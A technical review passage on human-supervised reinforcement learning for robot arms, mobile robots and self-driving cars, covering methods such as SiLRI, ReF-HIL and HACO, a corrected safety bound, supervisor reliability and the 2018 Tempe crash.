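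HIL-SERL averages 45% on these seven tasks, less than half its original score. HG-DAgger averages 55%, although HIL-SERL easily outperformed it in the original HIL-SERL paper.

The conditions explain much of the drop. On the first four tasks, training lasted only 40 to 65 minutes. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres in each direction, compared with less than ten in earlier studies, and the gripper could turn freely. An agent that must discover what earns a reward needs longer to search a larger space, whereas an imitator can copy the operator from the start. Both teams were also testing rivals to HIL-SERL, on tasks they had picked themselves. Neither table repeats the original tasks, so the results don't contradict the original ones, but they show that nobody should expect near-perfect performance on an arbitrary task after an hour of training.

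In the SiLRI experiments, moving the bin as the gripper approached reduced HIL-SERL's success rate from 93% to 33% and HG-DAgger's from 93% to 7%. SiLRI still succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts (93%).

### When the operator's corrections are imperfect

Even experienced operators can't always show the best action. In the SiLRI study's 20 demonstrations of hanging up the knot, operators picked it up in much the same way, but their movements varied widely where the task required precision. SiLRI therefore imitates operators closely where they are consistent and relies more on the reward where they are not.

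To do this, it fits a model to the human data that estimates the average action in each state and its spread, σ. A weight λ, which also depends on the state, balances the two goals. The agent minimises

[ −Q(s, agent's action) + λ × (distance to the average human action)² ] / (1 + λ)

Imitation receives 75% of the weight when λ is 3 and 23% when λ is 0.3. Training raises λ as long as the squared distance exceeds 6σ + 0.1. With a spread σ of 0.02, that tolerance is 0.22, so the agent has to stay fairly close to the human action. A spread of 0.2 raises the tolerance to 1.3, which lets the agent do something quite different. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3.

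In one test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained the robot to push the T-shaped block. Doing the task themselves took the skilled operator an average of 99 steps and the unskilled operator 125. SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% over the two runs, compared with 63% for HG-DAgger, whose results depended more on the operator. Two operators are too few to establish how much skill matters. SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, so an operator who makes the same mistake every time would teach it to the robot.

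Mo and colleagues don't take the operator's action as a target to copy exactly. They treat each intervention as a preference for the human action over the one the agent proposed. Besides learning from the reward, training reduces

gate × (distance to the human action − distance to the rejected action)

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts in each state. At an intervention, its target is

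σ( Q(s, human action) − Q(s, agent's current action) )

where σ is again the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, not the spread. If the human action has a value of 0.8 and the agent's current choice 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the agent later finds an action worth 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero, so the preference doesn't spread to places where the operator had no objection.

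On the bell task, a fixed gate of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 100% to 76%. A gate trained towards 0.5 only where people had intervened still reached 100%, though the robot took 3 seconds instead of 2.4 to press the bell. Limiting the preference to those places therefore seems to matter more for success than comparing the two values.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a permanent pull towards human actions can keep a robot from finding better ones. It instead uses the human data to decide where the robot should search. One network learns a reference action from successful human runs, and another scores how closely any action resembles what people did in that state. Actions that score at least 90% as high as the reference lie inside a "fence", where the robot seeks the action with the highest value. Training gives every action outside the fence a lower value than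 the reference, and that value falls with the square of the action's distance from the reference, which draws the robot back.

When the operator intervenes, ReF-HIL also lowers the relative value of up to ten preceding actions, or one second of the robot's own behaviour. This helps with long takeovers, because the mistake loses value even if the operator then finishes the task. Successful human runs set a floor for the value of the reference action, so the same correction doesn't make good human actions look worthless.

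On five tasks, the robot reached a 90% success rate after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that it learned more efficiently overall and succeeded more often than HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI. The training times may not be comparable with the original HIL-SERL times, which include pauses and the robot's reset movements. The fence restricts how the agent updates its policy and values, but it is not a safety barrier because it does not block commands to the motors.

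### Preventing damage or rescuing a stuck robot

Luo and colleagues recommend taking over when the robot is heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, and when it is stuck in behaviour that would take a long time to unlearn. The first kind of takeover can prevent an accident, while the second only saves time. They count both equally in their intervention rate.

SiLRI's operators intervened mostly to save time. They completed the first three to five episodes themselves. From then on, their rule was to let the robot explore after a severe deviation, because the SiLRI team had found that frequent corrections made the agent too dependent on help. During this exploration, the box around the workspace was the main protection.

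The reason for an intervention also affects what the robot learns from it. Mo and colleagues showed this with the sandbag. In their main experiment, the operator moved the robot to a position close to the path it should take. When the operator instead only steered it away from unsafe areas, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%.

An evasive movement is a poor demonstration of the task. SiLRI imitates it anyway, so the robot learns to retreat. OHP-RL does better because it also learns which action the operator rejected, but it still does worse than when the operator helps with the task. The comparison covers only one task, though it fits the argument behind RLIF that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. The result also means that an operator who concentrates on safety may teach the robot more slowly than one who helps with the task.

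ReF-HIL distinguishes brief corrections from takeovers that continue until the task is finished, and lets the operator mark states from which the robot can no longer succeed. These labels describe how an intervention went but not why it happened. For example, the operator could mark a state as unrecoverable whether the robot dropped a part or broke it. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "stuck" would record the reason, but would require one more decision from the operator.

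### Robots that move among people

A force limit like the one on an arm offers little protection when a mobile robot drives into someone. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor with the joystick has a more direct part in preventing accidents. The paper's method, PVP4Real, combines PVP's +1 and −1 labels with direct imitation of the supervisor and needs no reward.

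A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. The corridor contained obstacles, and people walked through it, sometimes straight into the robot's path. The robot chose five actions a second. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

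Peng, Liu and Zhou then tested four skills 20 times each. The robot drove straight and made emergency stops without a failure. It passed stationary obstacles in 85% of attempts and walking people in 90%. An agent trained to imitate a similar amount of recorded human driving succeeded in 25% to 60% of attempts, and often got stuck facing a wall.

The delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 also learned to follow a person across an empty car park from about four metres away. The Go2 succeeded in every test, even when the person turned sharply, which nobody had done during its training. The imitating agent lost the person in every sharp-turn test.

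The robot learned to drive from camera images in only seven minutes, but it failed to pass a walking person in two of 20 attempts, either touching the person or getting stuck. Peng, Liu and Zhou write that their method improves safety during training, yet they don't report how often the robot hit anything in those seven minutes.

### Drones have only simulated evidence

Goecks and colleagues designed their method for real drones but tested it only in a simulator, and they used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Four people took part in the landing task. After 10 demonstrations and 10 supervised flights, the drone landed successfully in 90% of tests, compared with 76% after 20 demonstrations.

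Training with interventions alone gave the worst results, because the drone began by acting randomly and was slow to learn stable behaviour. On a real drone, this early phase would also be the most dangerous for nearby people and equipment, which is a good reason to begin with demonstrations.

An unsupervised PPO agent learned to land every time after about 500 episodes when the simulator handled most of the flying, with a fixed rate of descent and only two controls left to the agent. It had not learned to land after 1,000 episodes with all four controls. A simulated drone can crash repeatedly without damage, but a team training real drones this way would run out of them. Goecks and colleagues left physical drones to future work and named the weight of the computing hardware as one obstacle.

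### Legged robots that need less help

A walking robot can fall before anyone has time to react, as in the SafeExplorer tests, and it repeatedly walks out of the training area. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for a person.

The robot, a seven-kilogram, four-legged Minitaur, learned several walking directions at once. At the start of each episode, software chose the direction that pointed towards the centre of the training area, so if the robot had wandered too far forwards, it practised walking backwards. An episode ended early if the robot approached the boundary, and a hand-written program stood it back up after a fall. The learning algorithm also had to keep the body's tilt within 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees to the side. A filter smoothed the agent's jerky commands to reduce wear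 on the motors.

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three training runs needed no manual help, and in the third, someone had to free the robot from a corner twice. An earlier system had needed hundreds of manual resets to learn a single direction. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, and required 20 to 30 resets, mostly because the training areas were smaller.

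Ha and colleagues measured how much a person had to help, which leaves out any fall after which the robot stood up by itself. They compared falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the tilt limit and more than 100 times without it. A well-chosen fixed penalty for tilting led to even fewer falls, but finding it would have taken many trial runs, which a real robot might not survive.

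### What the published numbers say about safety

Few of these studies count the harm that a supervisor is supposed to prevent.

| Study | Machine | Main measurements | Harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Robot arms | Success, speed, intervention rate | No count |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | Robot arms | Success, episode length, intervention rate | No count |
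| Mo and colleagues | Robot arm | Success, speed, intervention rate | No count |
| Peng, Liu and Zhou | Delivery robot, robot dog | Success | No count |
| Ha and colleagues | Four-legged robot | Reward, manual resets | Falls in simulation only |
| Goecks and colleagues | Simulated drone | Successful landings, amount of data | No count |

Such counts are possible, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they tested GAINS.

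The closest Luo and colleagues come to reporting damage from HIL-SERL training is noting that the computer started up after the robot assembled it. They take this as a sign that training had not damaged the delicate parts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many hard contacts or emergency stops occurred during training. Training took about 24 hours in total across 12 tasks. Even if nothing broke in that time, the rule used for the campus vehicle would exclude only rates above one breakage every eight hours.

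A falling intervention rate is weak evidence of safety. The rate can fall because the robot has become more careful, but also because it gets stuck less often or the operator has decided to let it explore. SiLRI's operators were told to hold back when the robot was behaving most strangely, which lowers the rate without making the robot safer.

It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the operator. Luo and colleagues trained some agents on real arms without any corrections, including agents that had seen no demonstrations and never learned the task. They were evidently willing to let unskilled agents practise on the hardware, which suggests that for the slower tasks the force limit provided most of the protection and the operator mainly sped up learning. Counting hard contacts with and without corrections would have shown how much safety the operator added. For most of the tasks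 this would have needed no new equipment, because the agents already received the force on the gripper as part of their input.

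## How reliable is the supervisor, and what can be guaranteed?

A force limit protects a robot arm even when its operator looks away. A car learning in traffic depends much more on its supervisor, who may overlook a danger, react too late or make a mistake after taking over. If researchers knew how often each of these failures happens, they could calculate how many crashes to expect during training.

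### The safety theorem for HACO

Li and colleagues attempt such a calculation for HACO. Their theorem limits V, the expected number of failures during training, with later failures counting for less. It uses three properties of the supervisor:

- ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the supervisor's own action leads to an unsafe state.
- κ measures how many unsafe proposals the supervisor would let through.
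- K′, the supervisor's tolerance, is the size of the range of actions they permit, in the state where that range is largest.

The theorem as printed reads

V ≤ [ ε + κ + γε²K′ / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the supervisor driving alone, which carries a risk of at most ε / (1 − γ). Letting the agent drive adds two further risks. The agent may propose an unsafe action that the supervisor overlooks, which contributes κ. Or it may take a harmless action that leads to a state where the supervisor later makes a mistake, which contributes at most γεK′ / (1 − γ). The last line of the proof adds these terms together, but ε turns into ε² without any reason. The correct sum is

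V ≤ [ ε + κ + γεK′ / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

The agent has two controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, so the range of actions has an area of 4, and a tolerant supervisor might permit nearly all of it. If it does, and ε and κ are both 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the printed formula gives 0.24 failures and the corrected one gives about 40. An agent that failed at every step would score only 100, so the corrected theorem guarantees very little.

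Another problem is that Li and colleagues define κ as an area, the part of the range of actions that is unsafe but that the supervisor would permit. Even if κ is only 0.001, an agent that always chose an action from that area would fail every time. The proof rules this out by treating the agent's probability density as if it never exceeded 1. That holds for an untrained agent that spreads its choices widely, but a trained agent concentrates on a few actions, where its density is much higher.

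### A simpler bound

Both problems disappear if κ is a probability, the chance at each step that the agent proposes an unsafe action and the supervisor lets it pass. A step can then fail in only two ways. Either an unsafe proposal passes, with a probability of at most κ, or the supervisor intervenes and does something unsafe, with a probability of at most ε. Adding up all the steps with their discounts gives

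V ≤ (ε + κ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

With the same numbers, this is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2 expected failures. The supervisor's tolerance no longer appears, because a permissive supervisor adds risk only by letting unsafe actions through, and κ already includes those.

Peng and colleagues print a slightly tighter version in their paper on PVP, though theirs counts actions that go against the supervisor's wishes, which need not be crashes:

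V ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ψ is the takeover rate. The supervisor can make a driving mistake only while driving, so ε applies only to that share of the time. At HACO's takeover rate of 28%, the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.13.

Peng and colleagues define ε as an average over many states, but this version of the formula requires the error rate during takeovers. People take over in difficult situations, where they probably make more mistakes than in ordinary driving.

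### How small the errors have to be

The limit of 0.2 failures gives little weight to most of the training because it discounts later steps. With a γ of 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 100, so the figure describes roughly the next ten seconds of driving. Without discounting, the expected number of failures is at most the number of steps multiplied by ε + κ. For HACO's 30,000 training steps, that limit is 60.

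| Goal: less than one expected failure in | Steps | Largest permissible ε + κ |
|---|---|---|
| HACO's training run | 30,000 | 0.00003 |
| The training run on the Tianjin campus | 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 km at 36 km/h | 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 |

An expected number of failures just below one is still a weak guarantee. To be 95% sure of no failures during HACO's training run, a team would need to keep ε + κ below about 0.0000017.

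Neither Li and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues measured ε or κ, but the crash counts allow a rough estimate. In Peng and colleagues' keyboard experiments, the person driving alone crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, so ε was about 0.0013. Supervised training had 77 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 0.0019 per step, and the person was driving for 37% of those steps. If people drive as well during takeovers as they do alone, their own mistakes explain 0.37 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.0005 crashes per step. The other 0.0014, about three quarters of the total, would come from dangers the supervisor missed or noticed too late.

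This split is uncertain, because if the person crashed four times as often during takeovers as in ordinary driving, those mistakes alone would explain every crash. Recording who was in control at each crash would settle the question and show whether a team should train its supervisors to drive better or to react sooner.

### Why the error rates don't hold in every state

Li and colleagues assume that ε and κ hold in all states. But suppose the car is travelling so fast towards the stopped van that even full braking can't prevent a collision. Every action is unsafe, so even a perfect driver has an error rate of 100%. Since ε has to cover the worst state, it becomes 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

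A better definition would count a state as unsafe if the supervisor can no longer prevent a crash, much as the calculation for a shield works backwards from collisions. A late takeover would then count as a missed intervention, and κ would depend on the car's speed and how quickly the supervisor responds.

Errors also come in clusters. If a supervisor had an independent one in 1,000 chance of overlooking a danger in each step of a tenth of a second, the chance of overlooking it for a whole second would be one in 10³⁰, so these lapses would almost never matter. Someone who watches the road perfectly but looks at a phone for five seconds in every 5,000 has the same average error rate. But that person misses 50 steps in a row, during which a car at 36 km/h travels 50 metres.

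Researchers can therefore learn little about safety from an average error rate unless they also know how long the lapses last. Tiredness and distraction make lapses longer, and they affect κ most when the supervisor has not needed to intervene for a long time.

### How quickly people take over

Most research on takeovers concerns partly automated cars, whose drivers may do something else until the car signals them to take over. The results vary widely, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, attributes to differences between drivers, driving contexts and takeover situations. Across 520 cases from the literature, the review reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported for four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, and the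 averages for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. At 36 km/h, a car travels almost 16 metres in the 1.58 seconds between the two overall averages.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out what makes drivers take over faster. Drivers tended to take over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done so in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing another task they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

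A person supervising a learning car has some of these advantages, since they take over often and are supposed to be watching the road with nothing in their hands. But they have to notice danger without being told, and a measurement that starts when the car asks them to take over leaves out the time this takes.

Simulator experiments may also overstate the delay. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a comparison in which similar groups of people switched between automated and manual driving in a simulator and on a real road. Drivers on the road switched about 30% faster, whether they were taking control or giving it up. None of these situations was urgent, so the result may not apply to emergencies.

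Averages are a poor guide to safety. Suppose a supervisor responds to 19 dangers out of 20 in one second but takes five seconds for the other. The average is 1.2 seconds. If the car always leaves a margin of two seconds, the average suggests that the supervisor can prevent every crash, but one danger in 20 ends in a collision. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that some participants in the combined studies may have taken much longer than the averages suggest. The participants also knew that they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert. The same data show that average response times and their spread rise together, so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable.

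A fast takeover can still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation and how much else they have to look at and think about. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats attention, comprehension, the decision to act and the ability to drive safely as separate parts of readiness. These develop at different speeds, so drivers may touch the wheel before they are ready. In the theorem's terms, a supervisor who rushes to take over may lower κ and raise ε.

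### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was following a mapped test route rather than exploring by reinforcement learning. But the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake, which is much the same job as supervising a learning car.

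The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
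| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a bend, 74 m from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises the emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

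The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the system did not warn her that it had detected an emergency.

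The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. To stop in time, the driver had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This limit is longer than the manufacturers' average takeover time of 1.14 seconds but shorter than the 2.72 seconds in the research literature. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, as the NTSB concludes, but would have had little time to spare.

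The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap of the route, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

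These figures show how wrong it can be to assume that errors are independent. A supervisor who looked away for a third of the time, in random tenths of a second, would hardly ever miss a pedestrian for long, but this operator looked away for five of the last six seconds.

The crash is weaker evidence about how attention fades in a conscientious supervisor. The show started streaming before the car reached public roads, so the operator chose to be distracted rather than gradually losing concentration. The NTSB found no sign that fatigue contributed. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Other factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

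### Why people trust a good agent too much

The NTSB regards the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. It cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. According to research it cites, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

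The Tempe operator had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. She had completed the route 73 times with the automated system driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. A team hopes to achieve this kind of reliability by the end of training, but it makes the supervisor's job harder.

The effect on safety follows from splitting κ into two factors:

κ = chance of an unsafe proposal × chance that the supervisor misses it

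Suppose that an agent early in training proposes an unsafe action once in 100 steps, and its alert supervisor misses one in 100 of these. Then κ is 0.0001. Later the agent proposes an unsafe action only once in 10,000 steps, but the supervisor has become less alert and misses half of them. Now κ is 0.00005, so it has only halved even though the agent proposes unsafe actions 100 times less often.

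Training a car from scratch keeps the supervisor busy at first, because a car that starts out driving randomly needs constant correction. A test of a few hours, like the one in Tianjin, would hardly expose the supervisor to the long quiet periods that encourage complacency. Training that continued for weeks would include such periods, so a low crash rate in the first hours might understate the risk.

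### Agents that tire their supervisors

A supervisor can also become less reliable when the agent requires too much attention. Peng and colleagues asked five students to rate four methods from 1 to 5 after using them. A higher stress score means the person felt more relaxed. The last column shows how much of the training the person spent in control in the main experiments with a keyboard.

| Method | Relaxation | Perceived performance | Steps under human control |
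|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 2.3 | 3.3 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 3.2 | 2.2 | 76% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.5 | 3.7 | 79% |
| PVP | 4.7 | 4.8 | 37% |

HACO was the most stressful method, although people had to drive less than with HG-DAgger or Intervention Weighted Regression. The amount of driving therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of stress. Peng and colleagues attribute the stress to jitter and sudden behaviour, which PVP reduces by leaving out HACO's random component.

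With the randomness put back into PVP in the CARLA simulator, the person had to control the car for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, so an erratic agent is more work to supervise as well as more unpleasant. But removing the randomness from HACO did not help. The person still drove for about 5,000 steps, and the share of successful test drives fell from 40% to 20%, although each version ran only once.

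Peng and colleagues randomised the order in which each person used the methods, so practice is unlikely to explain the scores. But a sample of five students is too small to distinguish between scores as close as 4.5 and 4.7. The study also measured how people felt, not whether they missed more dangers. A stressed supervisor plausibly has a higher κ, but a dull, smooth agent could also raise κ by making its supervisor less attentive.

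### Supervisors who drive badly

A poor supervisor crashes during takeovers and also teaches the agent to make the same mistakes. The theorem covers only the crashes. If the agent copies a bad habit, it later proposes more unsafe actions, and the supervisor may not recognise them as unsafe because the supervisor would do the same. An increase in ε can therefore also increase κ.

There is little direct evidence of how much this matters in driving. Peng and colleagues say that an appendix shows the damage done by poor demonstrations, but it contains only their version of the safety bound and no experiment with poor drivers. They suggest, but did not test, adding a penalty for crashes to the training so that the agent learns to avoid a supervisor's mistakes.

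Wu and colleagues came closest to such a test by comparing practised and unpractised supervisors, but their groups were too small to settle the question. On robot arms, the operator's skill affected the results of one method more than those of another, and the same may be true for cars. Until someone trains the same driving agent with good supervisors and with deliberately careless ones, teams have good reason to test their supervisors' driving first, as Peng and colleagues did.

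Poor controls can make a good driver worse. PVP had a higher crash count with a keyboard, for example, so a team can probably lower ε and κ by giving its supervisors better controls.

### What keeps a supervisor reliable

The simplest precaution is to limit working hours. Li et al. and Peng et al. kept each session to about an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it reduced this to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Shorter shifts should reduce tiredness, but they would not have prevented the crash, which happened when the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes.

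A second person in the car can notice what the first one misses. If each of two people independently missed one danger in 100, both would miss only one in 10,000. But two people who have both come to trust the car aren't independent. If the second person misses half of what the first one misses, the risk falls only by half. Uber had removed the second operator about five months before the crash and restored the position afterwards. The operator's main task was to record unusual events, but the NTSB argues that this person was also a safeguard and a reminder of the driver's duties.

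Cameras can show whether the supervisor is looking at the road. Uber already had a camera facing the operator, but its managers seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager.

Such a chime might have come too late in Tempe. If it had sounded after three seconds, the car would have been three seconds from the pedestrian. Stopping under full braking took 2.1 seconds, so the operator would have had 0.9 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. The system would have helped more by alerting a manager to the 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before the crash. A camera can't tell when someone looking at the road is thinking about something else, so it lowers only part of κ.

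Warnings about specific dangers have a similar weakness. People respond faster to a sound or vibration, but the warning has to come in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond their abilities. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone can respond that fast, so a supervisor who has learned to wait for warnings would be worse off than one who never received any.

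Talking to the supervisor may help as well. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is still unclear whether they took over control better. A question at the wrong moment could distract them from the road.

Driving slowly is more certain to help, because it gives every supervisor more time, however attentive they are. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 40 km/h on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres. It introduced the limit along with the second operator, the new camera, better training and new software, so we can't tell from its later record which change made the difference. The NTSB says only that the new oversight begins to address the problems.

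The best measurements concern automatic emergency braking, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The Volvo had such a system, but Uber had switched it off while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, with no action by the driver. The emergency brakes prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three.

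Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests support its findings. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber has since found a way to keep the brakes active during its tests. A learning car could have the same protection as a backup to its human supervisor, though it would help only with the kinds of obstacle the system can recognise.

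## Can software take over the supervisor's job?

A supervisor can watch only one learning car at a time, so a team that trains ten cars for 100 hours each needs 1,000 hours of human attention. *Found-RL* (2026), a platform for training self-driving agents, gives labour costs and supervisor fatigue as reasons to use an AI model instead of a human expert.

Researchers have tried handing different parts of the job to software. Some programs predict when a person would intervene, some decide when to call a person, and some make the correction themselves. Most of these studies measure the labour saved, usually as the share of steps under human control, but few measure how many dangers the software misses.

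### What 99% recall means

A detector's recall is the share of dangerous actions it catches. Suppose a learning car proposes a dangerous action once in 100 steps, and software with 99% recall replaces the supervisor. In 100,000 steps, the length of the training run on the Tianjin campus, the car proposes 1,000 dangerous actions. The software lets 10 through, or one every 17 minutes. To let through fewer than one on average, the software needs a recall above 99.9%.

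If the software also wrongly blocks 1% of the 99,000 harmless proposals, it raises 990 false alarms, as many as its correct ones.

High recall is also hard to prove. To be 95% sure that recall is above 99.9%, a team would have to test the detector on about 3,000 dangerous actions without a miss. Collecting 120 such actions for HIRL's Pong blocker took more than four hours.

### Predicting when a person would intervene

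In *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) trained an early detector of unsafe states in the racing game Assetto Corsa. The agent steered using only images of the screen, while a simple controller held the car at 50 km/h on an empty track. A person first drove for about two hours, and one network learned to imitate this driving. An instructor then alternated between driving safely and deliberately driving on or over the edge of the road. A second network learned from these recordings to rate each scene between −1 (dangerous) and 1 (safe). Whenever the rating fell below a threshold during reinforcement learning, the imitating network steered until the car was out of danger.

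The table shows the average number of accidents per 15,000 frames. Both agents started from the imitating network's policy.

| Frames of training | Without the detector | With the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 45,000 | 67 | 47 | 30% |
| 45,000 to 180,000 | 65.3 | 46.1 | 29% |
| 180,000 to 585,000 | 68.1 | 36.1 | 47% |
| 585,000 to 1,800,000 | 44.5 | 23.3 | 48% |

Over the whole period of about 50 hours of driving, this comes to about 3,400 accidents with the detector and 6,200 without it, so even the protected car had more than one accident a minute. The detector rated the scene and not the proposed steering, so it could sound the alarm when the car was already in danger. The imitating network could also fail to rescue the car. Hilleli and El-Yaniv don't report how many accidents had each cause, so the detector's recall during training is unknown. They suggest that a physical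 car might do better to stop and hand control to a human driver.

WHIRL, the system that Yin and colleagues built for their robot hand, uses predictions to change what the robot learns. It doesn't block any actions, and a person still watches and takes over when necessary. From the foot pedal's record of who was in control, a network learns the probability p that the person will be in control at the next step. The same model predicts the reward r and the probability d that the attempt is about to end. It also contains five predictors of the next state, and u measures how much they disagree. Training steers the policy towards actions with a high score:

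score = r − d − 0.4p − u

Suppose two grips differ only in the probability of a takeover, which is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first loses 0.24 points and the second 0.04, so the robot learns to prefer the second, even if neither grip has ever dropped the object. Yin and colleagues keep this probability out of the reward because it reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger. If it were part of the reward, it would also lower the value of earlier actions and could make the robot avoid harmless places.

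The researchers compared WHIRL with a similar system that had no predictive model. With WHIRL, the robot succeeded without help more often on all five tasks. For example, it picked up a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 attempts instead of 23, and opened a drawer in 19 of 20 instead of 15. At the end of the drawer training, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps instead of 11.3%. When the researchers kept the model but removed p from the score, the need for human control fell more slowly, so part of the benefit came from predicting takeovers.

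These results show that WHIRL saves labour, but Yin and colleagues don't count drops or hard contacts during training. Steps where the operator overlooked a danger are labelled safe in the data. One operator, who knew which method was in use, supervised every run, so the network learned that person's idea of danger. A more cautious operator might have to retrain it.

### Deciding when to call a person

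The safety of a robot-gated system depends on what triggers its requests for help. EnsembleDAgger requests help when the agent's uncertainty about its action is high. A failure detector uses earlier interventions to learn when people tend to take over. BCVA estimates the agent's chance of reaching its goal and requests help when the estimate falls below a threshold.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show how two of these triggers can fail in a single simulated drive. The uncertainty measure was low while the car was heading in a dangerous direction. They point out that uncertainty can drop after a few visits to a place, even if the place is still dangerous. The failure detector gave a high probability of needing help at a safe moment, probably because the people it had learned from were too cautious near hazards.

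Agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA) uses people's feedback to learn when to request help. A gating network estimates the long-term value of human control and of agent control in each state, and requests help when human control has the higher value. The person then drives for a fixed number of steps. They also say whether the moment deserved an intervention and whether they drove better than in their previous stretch. The gating network learns from both answers. The driving agent gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each handover, as in RLIF, and doesn't learn from the person's driving.

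Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students with little or no experience of the simulator. They added random control delays and changes of speed to make the students' supervision worse. Each training run lasted 20,000 steps.

| Method | Who or what triggers human control | Steps involving the person | Safety cost in training | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | The person | 100% | 64 | 17% |
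| RLIF | The person | 100% | 63 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | High uncertainty | 86.5% | 55 | 0% |
| Failure detector | Similarity to past interventions | 47% | 66 | 0% |
| BCVA | Low chance of success | 64.5% | 74 | 6% |
| AGSA | Learned from feedback | 39.5% | 51 | 40% |

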